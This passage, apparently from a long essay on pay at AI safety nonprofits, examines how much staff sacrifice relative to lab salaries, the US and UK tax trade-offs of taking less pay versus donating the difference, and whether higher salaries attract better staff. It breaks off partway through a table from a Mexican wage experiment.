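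Stern compared the competing job offers that each postdoctoral biologist received and found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid less. The result held when he excluded university jobs, but it depended on comparing offers to the same person. A study of AI safety salaries that only compared different researchers could easily miss the trade-off too.

Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates to choose between hypothetical job offers. The median candidate wanted 18 per cent more pay to accept a job that didn't let them publish, and 24 per cent put no value on publishing, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015). Among those most likely to look for research jobs in industry, more than a third would have given up publishing for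 no extra pay.

This survey may be the source of a figure now used in debates about AI pay. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) write that industry jobs that allow publishing attract people at salaries roughly 20 per cent lower. They link to their evidence without naming it, and it could also be Stern's work. If they used the survey's 18 per cent figure, the discount is about 15 per cent, because $100 is 15 per cent less than $118. That figure is also the median student's survey answer, not a measure of what employers save.

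For the engineer on $190,000, an 18 per cent premium comes to about $34,000. If the start-up would forbid publishing and the two jobs are otherwise alike, an engineer with the median taste for publishing would be sacrificing $16,000 of the $50,000 difference. A colleague with the same salary and offer who didn't care about publishing would be sacrificing all of it.

Why someone wants to publish also matters. In Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence*, an earlier study of 1,400 junior life scientists, some valued publishing because it would help their careers. For them a low salary is partly an investment, and they may ask for more later or leave. A researcher who spends two years building a publication record at a safety nonprofit and then takes a $400,000 job at a lab may have sacrificed nothing over their career.

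Scientists who think highly of their own ability put a higher price on publishing, but Sauermann and Roach found that they cost more to hire even when the job allows it. A nonprofit that lets its staff publish may therefore still have to pay these scientists more than others. Their research on technology start-ups found that people who like start-up work appear willing to accept lower pay for it, but ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* quotes their warning that autonomy needs careful management and may have drawbacks of its own.

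Employers don't always pay less for jobs that workers would accept at lower pay. A study covered in TechTarget's *Study: Workers will trade 25% of pay for remote, hybrid jobs* found that technology workers were willing to give up an average of 25 per cent of their pay for remote or hybrid work, yet companies did not pay less for such jobs. *Pay and Beyond* (2025), on rewards for AI skills, cites recent evidence that good pay and good conditions often go together because some firms can afford more of both. A lab may offer a higher salary, more computing power and more expert colleagues than a charity can. Researchers who value those things would be sacrificing more than the difference in pay by choosing the charity.

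University AI researchers offer a rough guide to the size of the pay gap. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, tracked 42,000 of them over two decades. Those who moved permanently to industry earned 63 per cent more than similar people who changed jobs within academia, and wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. That premium is far more than the 18 per cent that the median PhD candidate wanted for giving up publishing. Academics who stay must therefore value other things about university life, be making a sacrifice, or lack such offers. The people who moved presumably had the best offers, so the third explanation could account for a good deal. The best-paid 1 per cent of publishing scientists in industry earned $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics.

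### Four hard cases

The table applies the split to some awkward cases, using the same lab rate of $400,000 as the benchmark. All figures are invented and in thousands of dollars.

| Worker | Pay | Best offer | Break-even salary | Out of reach | Job benefits | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burned-out lab engineer | 190 | 400 | 240 | 0 | 160 | 50 |
| Philosopher with no lab offer | 120 | 90 | 100 | 310 | −10 | −20 |
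| Would work unpaid, for love of the puzzles | 190 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 | −190 |
| Would work unpaid, because of the stakes | 190 | 400 | 380 | 0 | 20 | 190 |

A pay sacrifice should be measured against the job the person would otherwise have chosen for their own sake, which need not be the best paid. The burned-out engineer could go back to the lab tomorrow for $400,000, but would be miserable there and would have left anyway, so the $210,000 difference in pay overstates their sacrifice. They are still giving up something, because they could have taken a calm job at an ordinary software company for $240,000. If they recover and would enjoy lab work again, the sacrifice could rise to nearly $210,000 without any change in salary.

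By contrast, giving up a lab's salary counts as a sacrifice for an engineer who avoids labs because they believe the labs' work is dangerous. That objection concerns other people's safety, so it is part of the cause. One person may have both reasons and may not know how much each contributes.

The philosopher earns $280,000 less than the lab rate but is not making a sacrifice, because their real alternative is a university post at $90,000. They would miss the security of that post, but they are $20,000 better off at the nonprofit. An employer that called their salary a sacrifice because it is far below lab pay would be comparing it with a job that isn't open to them. Some philosophers do get lab offers, and their figures would look more like the engineer's.

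The researcher who would work unpaid is harder to classify. One such researcher has savings, loves the puzzles and would do the same research even if it were useless, so the salary is a bonus. Another would much rather be at the lab and stays only because the work seems urgent. Both would accept the same salary, and their colleagues might see no difference between them. But the second is personally worse off by about $190,000 a year, which seems enough to call it a sacrifice. An economist might object that the second researcher is simply buying something they want, a safer world, but by that reasoning nobody ever makes a sacrifice, including someone who gives away a kidney.

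### Applying the evidence to AI safety staff

None of these studies set out to sample AI safety staff, and the household survey would measure their pay poorly even if it had included them. From 1998 it recorded weekly earnings only up to $2,885, or about $150,000 a year. Hirsch and colleagues assigned everyone above that limit an estimated average for their sex, so a man earning $190,000 at a nonprofit and a man earning $400,000 at a lab would appear to earn the same. The survey's finding that pay hardly changes when people switch sectors is therefore not evidence about a gap of that size.

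The Florida records contain the actual earnings of high earners, but they end in 2012, before the current competition for AI researchers, and cover a state that is not a centre of AI research. Their main lesson for AI safety is that a raw pay gap between two groups can be several times larger than the change in pay when one person moves between them. Multiplying the difference between lab and nonprofit salaries by the number of nonprofit staff will overstate what the staff have given up, probably by a lot, because many of them have no lab offer.

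Some people surely make a large sacrifice. A researcher who has a written lab offer, would enjoy the work there and turns it down for a nonprofit at half the pay is giving up most of the difference. It is not known how common such people are. Nonprofits could use Stern's method to find out by asking new staff which other offers they had, and how much pay they would have required if the nonprofit's work did no special good. The offers would be easy to check. The second answer would be less reliable, because a higher figure makes the sacrifice look more generous and helps staff ask for a raise.

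## Taking less pay compared with donating the difference

An employee who wants to give up $20,000 a year for AI safety can earn the money and donate it, or ask their employer to pay them $20,000 less. The equivalence argument is the claim that both do the same good. It concerns only pay that the worker's own employer would otherwise hand over, so it doesn't depend on how much of the wider pay gap is a sacrifice. The argument has five premises:

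1. The employer would really have paid the higher salary.
2. Taxes treat the two routes alike.
3. The employer keeps the money it saves.
4. The employer uses the money as well as the worker's chosen charity would.
5. The worker would really have donated the difference.

Taxes almost always favour taking less pay over donating the difference. When donating does more good, it is usually because a funder would take back the money the nonprofit saved on salary, or because another charity would use the money better.

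### Whether the employer would have paid more

Someone who asks for a low salary may save the employer less than they think, or nothing. Suppose the research engineer on $190,000 had asked for only $170,000 when they were hired, thinking this would save the nonprofit $20,000. If the nonprofit would have refused to pay more than $180,000, they saved it only $10,000. The estimated saving is most reliable when the employer has already put the higher figure in writing.

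Even a written offer of full salary can become outdated. In *Passing Up Pay*, Kaufman (2022) pointed out that an employer may be willing to pay the full salary at first but not a few years later, without anyone noticing, because money that nobody needs to spend feels less real. The risk grows with the amount waived. He also worried that people who know they are paid less may expect less of themselves, although they still take up their manager's time and a post that someone more productive could fill.

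### The tax difference

Let G be the gross pay given up and t the worker's marginal income tax rate, which is the rate on their last dollar of pay. Let p and e be the employee's and employer's payroll tax rates. Donating does not reduce US payroll taxes, which fund Social Security (the state pension) and Medicare (health insurance for older people).

A pay cut of G saves the employer G(1+e), where e is the employer's payroll tax rate. The worker's take-home pay falls by only G(1−t−p), where t and p are the worker's income tax and payroll tax rates. For a fair comparison, the donation should cost the worker the same amount after tax.

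If the worker can't deduct the gift from taxable income, each dollar donated costs them a dollar, so they can give G(1−t−p). If they can deduct all of it, each dollar donated lowers their income tax by t and costs them only 1−t, so they can give G(1−t−p)/(1−t).

Dividing the employer's saving by the gift gives a break-even ratio. It is the number of times as much good per dollar the chosen charity must do, compared with the employer, before donating is better:

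- Deductible gift: (1+e)(1−t)/(1−t−p)
- Non-deductible gift: (1+e)/(1−t−p)

The IRS's *Topic no. 751, Social Security and Medicare withholding rates* gives the rates for 2026. Employer and employee each pay 6.2 per cent for Social Security and 1.45 per cent for Medicare, or 7.65 per cent in all. Social Security tax stops once someone's pay for the year reaches $184,500, which leaves only the 1.45 per cent. For a cut of $20,000 and an income tax rate of 30 per cent, the results are:

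| | Pay below the Social Security limit | Pay above it |
|---|---|---|
| Employer saves | $21,530 | $20,290 |
| Deductible gift | $17,814 | $19,586 |
| Non-deductible gift | $12,470 | $13,710 |
| Break-even ratio, deductible | 1.21 | 1.04 |
| Break-even ratio, non-deductible | 1.73 | 1.48 |

High earners pay an additional 0.9 per cent Medicare tax, which their employers don't match. For a single person, it applies to pay above $200,000 and raises the two ratios in the right-hand column to 1.05 and 1.50.

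Only payroll taxes make a fully deductible gift smaller than the employer's saving from a pay cut. These taxes hardly matter above the Social Security limit, so a well-paid researcher who can deduct everything should choose almost entirely on which organisation would use the money better. For someone who can't deduct, a pay cut saves the employer much more than they could donate, so donating is better only if the recipient would use the money much better than the employer.

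Kaufman's own example gives nearly the same result. He imagined that he and his wife earned $300,000 between them and donated half, leaving $99,000 to live on after tax. They would have the same $99,000 if they accepted joint pay of $130,000 and donated nothing. Their employers would then save $183,000, including payroll tax, which is 1.22 times the $150,000 donation. The $33,000 difference would otherwise go to tax.

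The ratios assign no value to tax revenue, which exaggerates the advantage of a pay cut. In the $20,000 example, the government collects $3,716 if the worker makes a deductible gift and $9,060 if the gift is not deductible. If government spending did a tenth as much good per dollar as the employer, the break-even ratios below the Social Security limit would fall from 1.21 to 1.19 for a deductible gift and from 1.73 to 1.65 for a non-deductible one. Kaufman thought government spending was valuable, but much less so than spending by the best charities. Someone who values government spending more than he did has less reason to take the pay cut.

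### Who can deduct a gift in the United States

Most Americans get little or no tax deduction for an ordinary gift. To deduct more than a token amount, they must itemise, by listing their deductible expenses instead of taking a flat standard deduction. For 2026 the standard deduction is $16,100 for a single person and $32,200 for a married couple filing jointly (IRS, 2025). UF/IFAS's *New Rules for Charitable Tax Deductions* (2026) reports that about 91 per cent of filers take the standard deduction.

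Since 2026, people who don't itemise can deduct up to $1,000 in cash gifts, or $2,000 for a couple, while people who do itemise can deduct only the part of their gifts above 0.5 per cent of their income (IRS, 2026). A further limit reduces the deductions of single people with taxable incomes above $640,600, which is more than any salary on the tax returns covered earlier. According to Johnson & Wales University, the new $1,000 deduction excludes gifts to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that let a donor take the deduction now and recommend the final recipients later.

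The engineer on $190,000 shows how much this matters. Assume they are single, live in a state without an income tax and pay 24 per cent federal income tax on their last $20,000. Only $14,500 of that $20,000 falls below the Social Security limit. A $20,000 pay cut would therefore save the employer $21,189 and reduce the engineer's take-home pay by $14,011. For the same personal cost, the engineer could instead give:

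| Engineer's tax position | Gift per year | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the standard deduction | $14,251 | 1.49 |
| Gives three years' money in one year | $16,641 | 1.27 |
| Already itemises, because of a mortgage and property tax | $18,136 | 1.17 |

The middle row uses bunching. In Miami University's example, a donor who usually gives $12,000 a year gives $36,000 in 2026 and itemises, then takes the standard deduction for the next two years. Bunching recovers a good part of the lost deduction, but it requires the discipline to save money for charity and then give it away. People who give away a large share of their income every year need it less, because their gifts alone exceed the standard deduction.

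### Gift Aid and National Insurance in Britain

British donors don't have to itemise. Under Gift Aid, a charity reclaims the basic 20 per cent income tax on a donation, so a gift of £80 becomes £100. A donor who pays the higher rate of 40 per cent can then claim back another £20. Payroll Giving provides the same income tax relief, but the employer takes the gift out of the worker's pay before income tax and after National Insurance, the British payroll tax, according to HMRC's *Chapter 4 payroll giving*. The formula for a deductible gift applies to both schemes.

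Employees pay National Insurance at 8 per cent on earnings up to £967 a week and 2 per cent above that in 2026/27, according to LITRG's *Tax and NIC rates and bands*. Employers pay 15 per cent, with no upper limit. For a pay cut of £10,000:

| | Basic-rate taxpayer | Higher-rate taxpayer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer saves | £11,500 | £11,500 |
| Gift with tax relief | £9,000 | £9,667 |
| Gift without tax relief | £7,200 | £5,800 |
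| Break-even ratio with relief | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| Break-even ratio without relief | 1.60 | 1.98 |

In Britain, the employer's 15 per cent keeps the ratio well above 1 even for high earners. For an American on a similar salary who can deduct the whole donation, the two options are almost equal. The bottom row applies to anyone in Britain who wants to support a group that doesn't qualify for relief, such as a foreign nonprofit with no British partner to receive the money. For a higher-rate taxpayer, donating to that group matches taking less pay only if the group does about twice as much good per pound as their employer.

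### When a funder takes back the saving

A funder that sees a smaller wage bill may make a smaller grant. Let c be the share of the saving by which the funder cuts its grant. Let v be the good that a dollar does in the funder's next-best use, compared with a dollar at the employer. Each dollar saved is then worth (1−c) + cv, and the break-even ratio changes in proportion. For the $20,000 cut below the Social Security limit:

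| Share of the saving the funder takes back | Value of the funder's next-best use | Effective saving | Ratio, deductible | Ratio, non-deductible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | $21,530 | 1.21 | 1.73 |
| Half | Equal to the employer's | $21,530 | 1.21 | 1.73 |
| Half | Half the employer's | $16,148 | 0.91 | 1.29 |
| All | Half the employer's | $10,765 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| All | Zero | $0 | 0 | 0 |

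When the ratio is below 1, donating is better even if the chosen charity does somewhat less good per dollar than the employer. The choice depends on how the funder would use the money it takes back. Kaufman liked the other grants made by his employer's likely funders, so he didn't mind if the money ended up with them.

How much a funder takes back probably depends on timing. A nonprofit that already has a grant for two or three years, as Redwood and Epoch do, can spend the saving on something else until the grant ends, unless the grant's terms forbid it. If the nonprofit then proposes a renewal budget with the reduced salary, the funder keeps the whole saving from then on without deciding to. The nonprofit could prevent this by budgeting for the full salary and telling the funder how it will use the difference.

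The value of the funder's next-best use of the money is harder to estimate. If the shortage of people makes it hard for Coefficient Giving to find grants to make, an extra $20,000 may sit unspent for years or go to a marginal project. For staff at a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving already funds generously, this seems the best reason to take the full salary and donate to something the large funders overlook or can't support. One example is a political candidate, because US law caps how much any one person can give to a campaign. Such gifts are not tax-deductible, so the figures in the last column apply.

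A donation to another charity can also lead that charity's funder to give it less, so donating to an organisation that depends on the same funder as the employer does not avoid the problem. Suppose the funder takes back half of either the pay cut or the donation, and its next-best use for the money is half as good as the employer's. For a deductible gift to do more good than the pay cut, the other charity would then have to do 1.31 times as much good per dollar as the employer, compared with 1.21 times if the funder took nothing back.

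### The employer or another charity

The organisation where someone does the most good by working isn't necessarily the best one for them to donate to. *Ask Giving What We Can anything, all week* uses the example of GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty. GiveDirectly may be the best employer for many of its staff, who may still think their next dollar would do more good at the Malaria Consortium. People choose a job partly because it suits their skills, and a good fit is no reason to think the employer uses money unusually well.

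Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Should effective altruism have a norm against donating to employers?*, wrote that staff have reasons to overrate their employer, because a high opinion of it makes them feel better about the job and helps them persuade others to fund it. But staff may also know things that funders can't see, such as whether a project is going well or the director makes good decisions. Cotton-Barratt thought that giving to an employer makes sense when the organisation is very small or new, because its staff then know far more than outside donors, and makes less sense as the organisation grows.

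Beliefs about which charity is better will often outweigh the tax advantage. In the same Giving What We Can thread, a questioner quoted the charity's estimate that a dollar given to the best charities can often do 100 times as much good as one given to others. The differences among good AI safety groups are surely much smaller, but an employee could easily believe that one is twice as useful as another, which would outweigh even the factor of 1.73 for a non-deductible gift. But nobody can measure the difference between two safety research groups to within 20 per cent, so a worker who thinks they are about equally good should choose based on tax.

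Some people would rather donate the difference so that they can support more than one approach. An engineer who spends their whole career on AI control, for example, might want to donate to policy work in case control fails. This makes sense for someone who wants to be confident of having done some good, but it is less convincing if the goal is to do the most good on average, because the field already spreads its money and effort over many approaches.

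### Whether the worker would really donate

Many people who plan to donate spend some of the money instead. If the worker in the first example donated only half of the planned $17,814, the charity would have to do 2.42 times as much good per dollar as the employer to match the pay cut. The worker would benefit from keeping the other half, but the equivalence argument depends on donating all of it.

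According to Cotton-Barratt, one advantage of salary reductions is that they take little effort and avoid loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Money that never reaches a bank account is easier to do without. A standing order to a charity on payday offers most of the same benefit.

A pay cut may also replace donations that the worker would have made anyway. Someone who used to give $5,000 a year might stop after taking a $20,000 cut, feeling that they have done their share. Their net contribution is then less than $20,000.

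### Why redirected pay can still be taxable

Employees may not be able to combine the tax treatment of a pay cut with a free choice of charity. If an employee asks their employer to pay them $20,000 less and send the money to a charity they name, tax authorities often still treat that money as the employee's income.

The American rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lucas v. Earl* (1930). Guy Earl, a lawyer, had a contract with his wife under which they jointly owned whatever either earned, and he argued that he owed tax on only half of his salary and fees. The court ruled that he owed tax on all of it because he had earned it. In *Helvering v. Eubank*, the court ruled that a former insurance agent owed tax on commissions he had signed over to someone else before they were due.

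Refusing pay outright is different, as the case of the banker A. P. Giannini shows. He ran the Bancitaly Corporation without pay until 1927, when its board voted him 5 per cent of the year's net profits. His share had reached $445,704 by late July, according to Quimbee's *Commissioner v. Giannini*. When he learned of this, he refused to take anything for the rest of the year. The corporation later gave the refused money to the University of California for a foundation of agricultural economics named after him, and the tax authority wanted to tax him on that money.

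Giannini won his tax case on appeal in 1942. According to LexPlug's *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Giannini*, the court held that someone who unconditionally refuses pay before receiving it has no income from it, and that merely suggesting a charitable use for the money is not the same as controlling it. The Board of Tax Appeals had noted in *Giannini v. Commissioner* (1940) that the corporation, not Giannini, handled the details of the gift.

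It can be hard to tell when a suggestion about where forgone pay should go becomes an instruction. In the 1930s, officials had to explain why Eleanor Roosevelt owed no tax on lecture proceeds that went to charity. The Senate Finance Committee's *Tax Evasion and Avoidance* acknowledges that "the line is not always easy to draw", and records that the authorities had for years treated charity concerts, prize fights and baseball games the same way, while watching for performers who used the practice as a cover for redirecting ordinary income.

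British rules are similar. Employees owe no tax on pay they give up before the law treats them as having received it, but giving it back afterwards doesn't cancel the tax, according to *EIM42710*, a page in the staff manual of HMRC, the tax authority. HMRC's *EIM42715* gives the example of *Parker v Chapman*, in which a director was entitled to a commission, chose not to insist that his company pay it, and still owed tax on it. Even pay given up early is taxable if the employee gives it up on condition that the employer passes it to a particular charity, according to the accountancy firm Bishop Fleming.

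### Reinstein's proposal

In *Proposed* (November 2022), the economist David Reinstein suggested a way to combine the benefits of taking less pay and donating the difference. Employers and funders in effective altruism would let staff give up part of their pay to a general fund. Staff would advise on where the money went, and the fund would generally follow their advice. Reinstein estimated that without such a scheme, a charity might receive only about $0.65 of each extra dollar an employer pays to a worker who donates it.

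The potential gain is large. In the earlier example, the worker's favourite charity would receive the employer's full saving of $21,530 instead of a gift of $17,814 or $12,470, and the worker would no longer have to decide whether their employer deserves the money.

Reinstein had asked one person with expertise, who thought the scheme would work if it was clearly a salary reduction, the promise to follow the employee's wishes was only implicit, and the employer kept ultimate control. He compared it to a donor-advised fund. Two people who replied were doubtful. Jason guessed that the tax authority would treat the money as income that the employee had assigned to someone else. Kaufman had heard that it would probably count as income if the employee chose the amount and had influence over where it went.

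The doubters seem to have the better case. The comparison with donor-advised funds doesn't help, because those funds don't turn salary into untaxed income. People generally put in money they have already earned and then claim a deduction. Giannini refused money once and suggested a use for it, while Reinstein's scheme would invite staff to choose a charity every year, knowing the fund would nearly always comply. The employer could reduce the legal risk by ignoring some of the advice, but staff would then have less reason to take part.

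He also wanted to protect staff from pressure to give. Someone independent would run the scheme and hide participants' names from managers and funders, and the money would generally not return to the employer. Keeping the amounts and recipients secret might also stop funders from cutting their grants to the chosen charities. He was less worried that outsiders would think staff lacked faith in their own organisation, since people may want to hedge or may enjoy giving directly.

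Jason suggested two alternatives and stressed that anyone trying them should consult a tax lawyer first. In one, an employer whose staff all donate at least $5,000 a year would cut every salary by $3,750 and match the first $1,250 each person donates three to one. An employee who gives $1,250 would then direct $5,000 to charity. This seems less risky because matching schemes are common, but anyone who stopped donating would still take the $3,750 pay cut without receiving the match, so it would suit only a workplace where nearly everyone gives.

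The other alternative is a swap. An employee at one charity who wants to give $5,000 to a second would find someone there who wants to support the first, and each would ask their own employer for a $5,000 pay cut. An algorithm could match people across many organisations. But HMRC's *EIM42705* defines a waiver as giving up pay and getting nothing in return, and a British tax inspector might well decide that a swap doesn't qualify, because each person takes the cut in exchange for the other's.

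### Pensions, later salaries and second thoughts

A pay cut can reduce a worker's pension as well as take-home pay, because many employers contribute a percentage of salary. If the rate is 5 per cent, a $20,000 cut also costs the worker $1,000 a year in contributions and saves the employer the same amount. The worker and employer could agree to base contributions on the salary before the cut.

Taking less pay may also reduce an American worker's Social Security pension, but this is a weak objection. Kaufman calculated in 2022 that a worker on $150,000 and their employer together paid about $19,000 a year in Social Security tax for a pension of $36,000 a year from age 67. Investing about $2,800 a year from age 22 would produce the same income if returns were an optimistic 6 per cent above inflation. At 4 per cent, the worker would still need only about $4,600 a year to fund a 25-year retirement.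 Pay above the Social Security limit earns no extra pension.

Mortgage lenders look at what an employer pays, so taking a lower salary may limit how much someone can borrow. But a lower official income can help a family applying for college aid or subsidised housing.

Future employers may assume that a low salary means a junior role. This shouldn't matter much to an experienced engineer who can get several competing offers, and some US states forbid employers to ask about past pay. But someone who has worked only at nonprofits has less other evidence of seniority. Taking less pay also makes it awkward to ask the current employer for a raise. Kaufman imagined a worker who takes $75,000 when they could have $100,000. The worker later thinks their work is worth $120,000 and would accept $90,000 of that. They would be negotiating for a $15,000 raise when they could already get $25,000 more by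 ending the reduction.

Donors can change their minds more easily than employees who take reduced pay. A donor can switch charities next month without telling anyone, or save the money until something better comes along. An employee who loses faith in the organisation has to ask for their full salary back, which may look disloyal. Waiving pay also leaves less of a record. A US charity must acknowledge a gift of $250 or more in writing if the donor wants to deduct it, as the IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions* explains, but an employee who waives pay has no receipt unless the employer agrees to write one.

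### What counts towards a pledge

Pay given up by passing over a better-paid job does not count towards the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10 per cent of income, according to the charity's *How does working at a nonprofit or charity change my pledge?* Grace Adams, its head of marketing, took a pay cut of about 30 per cent when she left a corporate job and still donates at least a tenth of what she now earns. Unpaid work does not count either, according to the charity's *Does volunteering count towards my giving pledge?*

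In *Ask Giving What We Can anything, all week*, Moore gave two conditions that a voluntary salary reduction must meet to count, offering them as guidance and not a formal position. The worker must believe that the money does at least as much good at their employer as it would at any other nonprofit, allowing for taxes. They must also have been due the higher salary for their current job, and be able to return to that salary whenever they wish.

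If the engineer's contract sets a salary of $190,000 and they ask their employer to pay only $171,000, the $19,000 they give up would fulfil the pledge for that year. A founder can do the same if the board and funders have approved the full salary. It isn't enough to be confident that one could have negotiated more. One questioner, who worked in India, earned barely enough to cover their expenses at an organisation with little money to pay more. Their low salary wouldn't count towards the pledge. They could still take it, because it covers a lifetime and allows people to give less in hard years and more later.

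British donors can count the tax that a charity reclaims through Gift Aid toward a pledge to give 10 per cent of their income. Giving What We Can's *Does Gift Aid count toward my pledge?* recommends that donors who do this calculate the 10 per cent from their income before tax. Someone earning £50,000 would then have a pledge of £5,000, and could meet it by giving £4,000 and letting the charity reclaim £1,000.

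Moore also advised people to consider whether their employer is short of funds and how its funders would respond. A researcher whose nonprofit has just received a large multi-year grant may therefore struggle to meet the first condition, even if their contract states the full salary.

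## Whether higher pay brings in better staff

When an employer raises pay, more people may apply, more of those it selects may accept, and fewer staff may leave. Economists measure the combined response as the elasticity of labour supply to that employer, which is the percentage change in the number of workers divided by the percentage change in pay. With an elasticity of 2, a 10 per cent raise brings about 20 per cent more workers.

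Suppose a nonprofit finds ten suitable applicants a year and makes offers to all of them. Six accept and stay for three years on average, so the nonprofit settles at 18 staff. If 10 per cent more pay raised the number of applicants, the acceptance rate and the average stay by a tenth each, to 11 applicants, 66 per cent and 3.3 years, the nonprofit would settle at about 24 staff. An employer with only 18 posts could fill vacancies sooner or turn more people away. Its staff would improve only if some of the extra applicants were better and it could tell which ones.

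### Two payroll calculations

A $3 million payroll covers 20 people at $150,000 or 15 at $200,000, so each member of the smaller team must produce a third more to match the larger one. If each employee also needs $50,000 a year for office space, equipment and payroll taxes, the 20 people cost $4 million, which would cover 16 at the higher salary. Each of the 16 would then need to produce only a quarter more.

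A raise seldom makes the same person a third more productive, so most of the improvement has to come from new people, or from good people who would otherwise have left. Suppose ten of the 15 would have stayed on $150,000 and are no more productive after the raise. The other five must then do the work of ten. This target is much easier to meet for a new organisation hiring its whole team than for one with a settled staff.

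Paying one new hire more can also mean paying everyone more. Suppose a nonprofit has 20 employees who each earn $150,000, and the candidate it most wants will come only for $200,000. If it must raise all 20 salaries to match, the hire costs $1.2 million a year, of which $1 million goes to existing staff. For $1.2 million, the nonprofit could have hired eight new employees at the old salary. If only the four colleagues with the same job get a raise, the cost is $400,000.

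The obvious reason to keep colleagues' pay in line is to avoid resentment. A 2017 survey asked leaders in effective altruism how they might spend more money on attracting talent, and about a third worried that paying a new hire a high salary would force them to raise existing salaries. Naik (2014), in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*, considered several reasons why an employer with money might still fail to hire, and found this concern for pay equality among the most convincing.

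Colleagues' pay can rise even where nobody cares about fairness. An employer usually pays something between the least a worker would accept and the most it is willing to pay. Once similar engineers learn that one of them got $200,000, they know the employer is willing to pay at least that much, and can hold out for the same. The $1 million isn't all wasted, since some of the 20 might otherwise have left and others will donate part of their raise.

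### Behar's argument and the replies

Jon Behar, who worked in effective altruism and acknowledged he stood to gain from higher pay, argued that the movement's employers had caused many of their staff shortages by paying too little. He proposed calling an organisation talent constrained only if it can't easily hire the people it needs at competitive pay. By that definition, a charity has a pay problem if it offers $75,000 to someone who could earn $150,000 at a company and then can't fill the post.

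Behar's best evidence was which posts were hard to fill. In 2018, leaders said they most lacked people with experience in government, policy, AI, management and operations. Meanwhile, able young people found it very hard to get jobs at these organisations. Low pay would produce this pattern because experienced people usually have better offers and are more likely to have children and mortgages. Younger people may also care more about the job's status and the sense of belonging it gives them. But the movement was young, as Behar acknowledged, and would have had few experienced members whatever it paid.

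For the post where candidates could earn $75,000 at other nonprofits or $150,000 at a company, Behar suggested offering about $100,000. People set on charity work would find that very attractive, and undecided people might accept it.

Someone involved in hiring at 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good, replied that employers already raise an offer when they think it will secure a candidate. A general raise would therefore add few people. In this person's experience, salary was a key factor in fewer than a fifth of candidates' choices between 80,000 Hours and similar organisations. They guessed that doubling salaries across the movement would enlarge the pool of talent by only about 10 per cent, and illustrated the cost with ten staff who each earn $100,000 and do work worth $1 million a year:

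| Raise | Staff | Payroll | Value of work | Value minus payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $1.0m | $10m | $9.0m |
| 20% | 11 | $1.32m | $11m | $9.68m |
| 82% | 11 | $2.0m | $11m | $9.0m |
| 100% | 11 | $2.2m | $11m | $8.8m |

If raising pay brings in only one more person, a raise of up to about 82 per cent is worthwhile. The person who made this estimate would stop well short of that, because donors may dislike high salaries and pay is hard to cut later. The estimate also depends on a funder covering the extra cost. An employer limited to its original $1 million budget could afford only eight people after a 20 per cent raise.

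The reply is persuasive about people who have already applied, but an employer can't improve its offer to someone who never got in touch because they assumed a charity would pay badly. A candidate with dependants is especially likely to assume this when the advertisement gives no salary. Asking whether salary decided the choices of actual candidates also misses these people.

Another objection to Behar was that people who really want to work for a cause will accept 60 per cent of the market rate as readily as 90. Behar agreed that many would, but said that people with student loans or parents to support would not. He also expected a raise from 60 to 70 per cent to help more than a raise from 70 to 80.

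Higher pay would not fix every staff shortage. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, a response to surveys in which employers put very high values on recent hires, explains that a candidate may have the right abilities but no way yet to demonstrate them, or may be bad at resolving conflicts with colleagues. 80,000 Hours popularised the idea of "talent gaps" in 2015, but later clarified in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* that fields usually lack specific skills rather than talent in general. That makes a raise for the scarce role easier to defend than a raise for everyone, though colleagues who hear about it may object.

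### Why people turn these jobs down

*Considerations on Compensation*, a forum post by a software engineer who donated to MIRI, goes through the reasons why people don't work for a cause, including many who already support it. Money can remove some of them:

| Reason | Whether higher pay would help |
|---|---|
| They don't know that the nonprofit pays well | Only if the employer publicises its salaries |
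| They have a mortgage or children | Yes, if it covers those costs |
| They want savings in case their plans change | Yes |
| Leaving industry would reduce their later earnings | Yes, but it may take more than matching their current salary |
| Family or friends would look down on the job | Slightly |
| They expect to enjoy industry work more | Sometimes |
| They are still at university | Slightly |
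| They know about the cause and doubt it | No |

The loss of later earnings is easy to overlook. If an engineer spends five years at a charity and then earns $30,000 a year less for the next ten years than they otherwise would have, they lose $300,000 on top of any pay they gave up at the charity. The post makes an exception for organisations that do large-scale machine learning research, which look as good on a CV as a technology company. A web developer at a safety nonprofit therefore has more reason to worry about later earnings than someone who trains models there.

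Savings matter less to people who are sure that powerful AI will arrive soon, but still matter quite a lot to people who are only fairly sure. The post also suggests that a charity that matched big technology firms' pay would get noticed by engineers who had never heard of the cause. That might bring in good people, but the employer would have to screen out those who only pretended to care about the cause.

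### The Mexican wage experiment

A recruitment drive by Mexico's federal government provides much better evidence than these guesses. In 2011 a new programme set out to hire 350 community development agents, who would identify shortcomings in public services in poor municipalities, some with serious drug violence, and work with the authorities to fix them. It advertised at 113 colleges in 106 localities. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the drive to test how pay affects recruitment. Advertisements in 65 randomly chosen localities offered 5,000 pesos a month, then about $500, and those in the other 41 offered 3,750 pesos. Colleges in the same locality advertised the same wage so that applicants wouldn't just pick the better-paid advertisement.

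The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam on reasoning, personality and motivation. The programme excluded 379 people with low reasoning scores, then drew names at random from groups of the remaining applicants with similar scores and the same advertised wage. These were the main results:

| Measure | At 3,750 pesos | Difference at 5,000 pesos |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per locality | 18.1 | 4.7 more (not statistically significant) |
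| Monthly pay in last job | 3,480 pesos | 819 pesos more |
| Had work experience | 46% | 17 points higher |
| Score on a 12-item reasoning test | 8.5 | 0.5 higher |
| Public-service motivation | Baseline | 0.09 standard deviations higher |
| Did charity work in the past year | 61% | 10 points lower |
| Selected applicants who took the job | 43% | 15 points higher |

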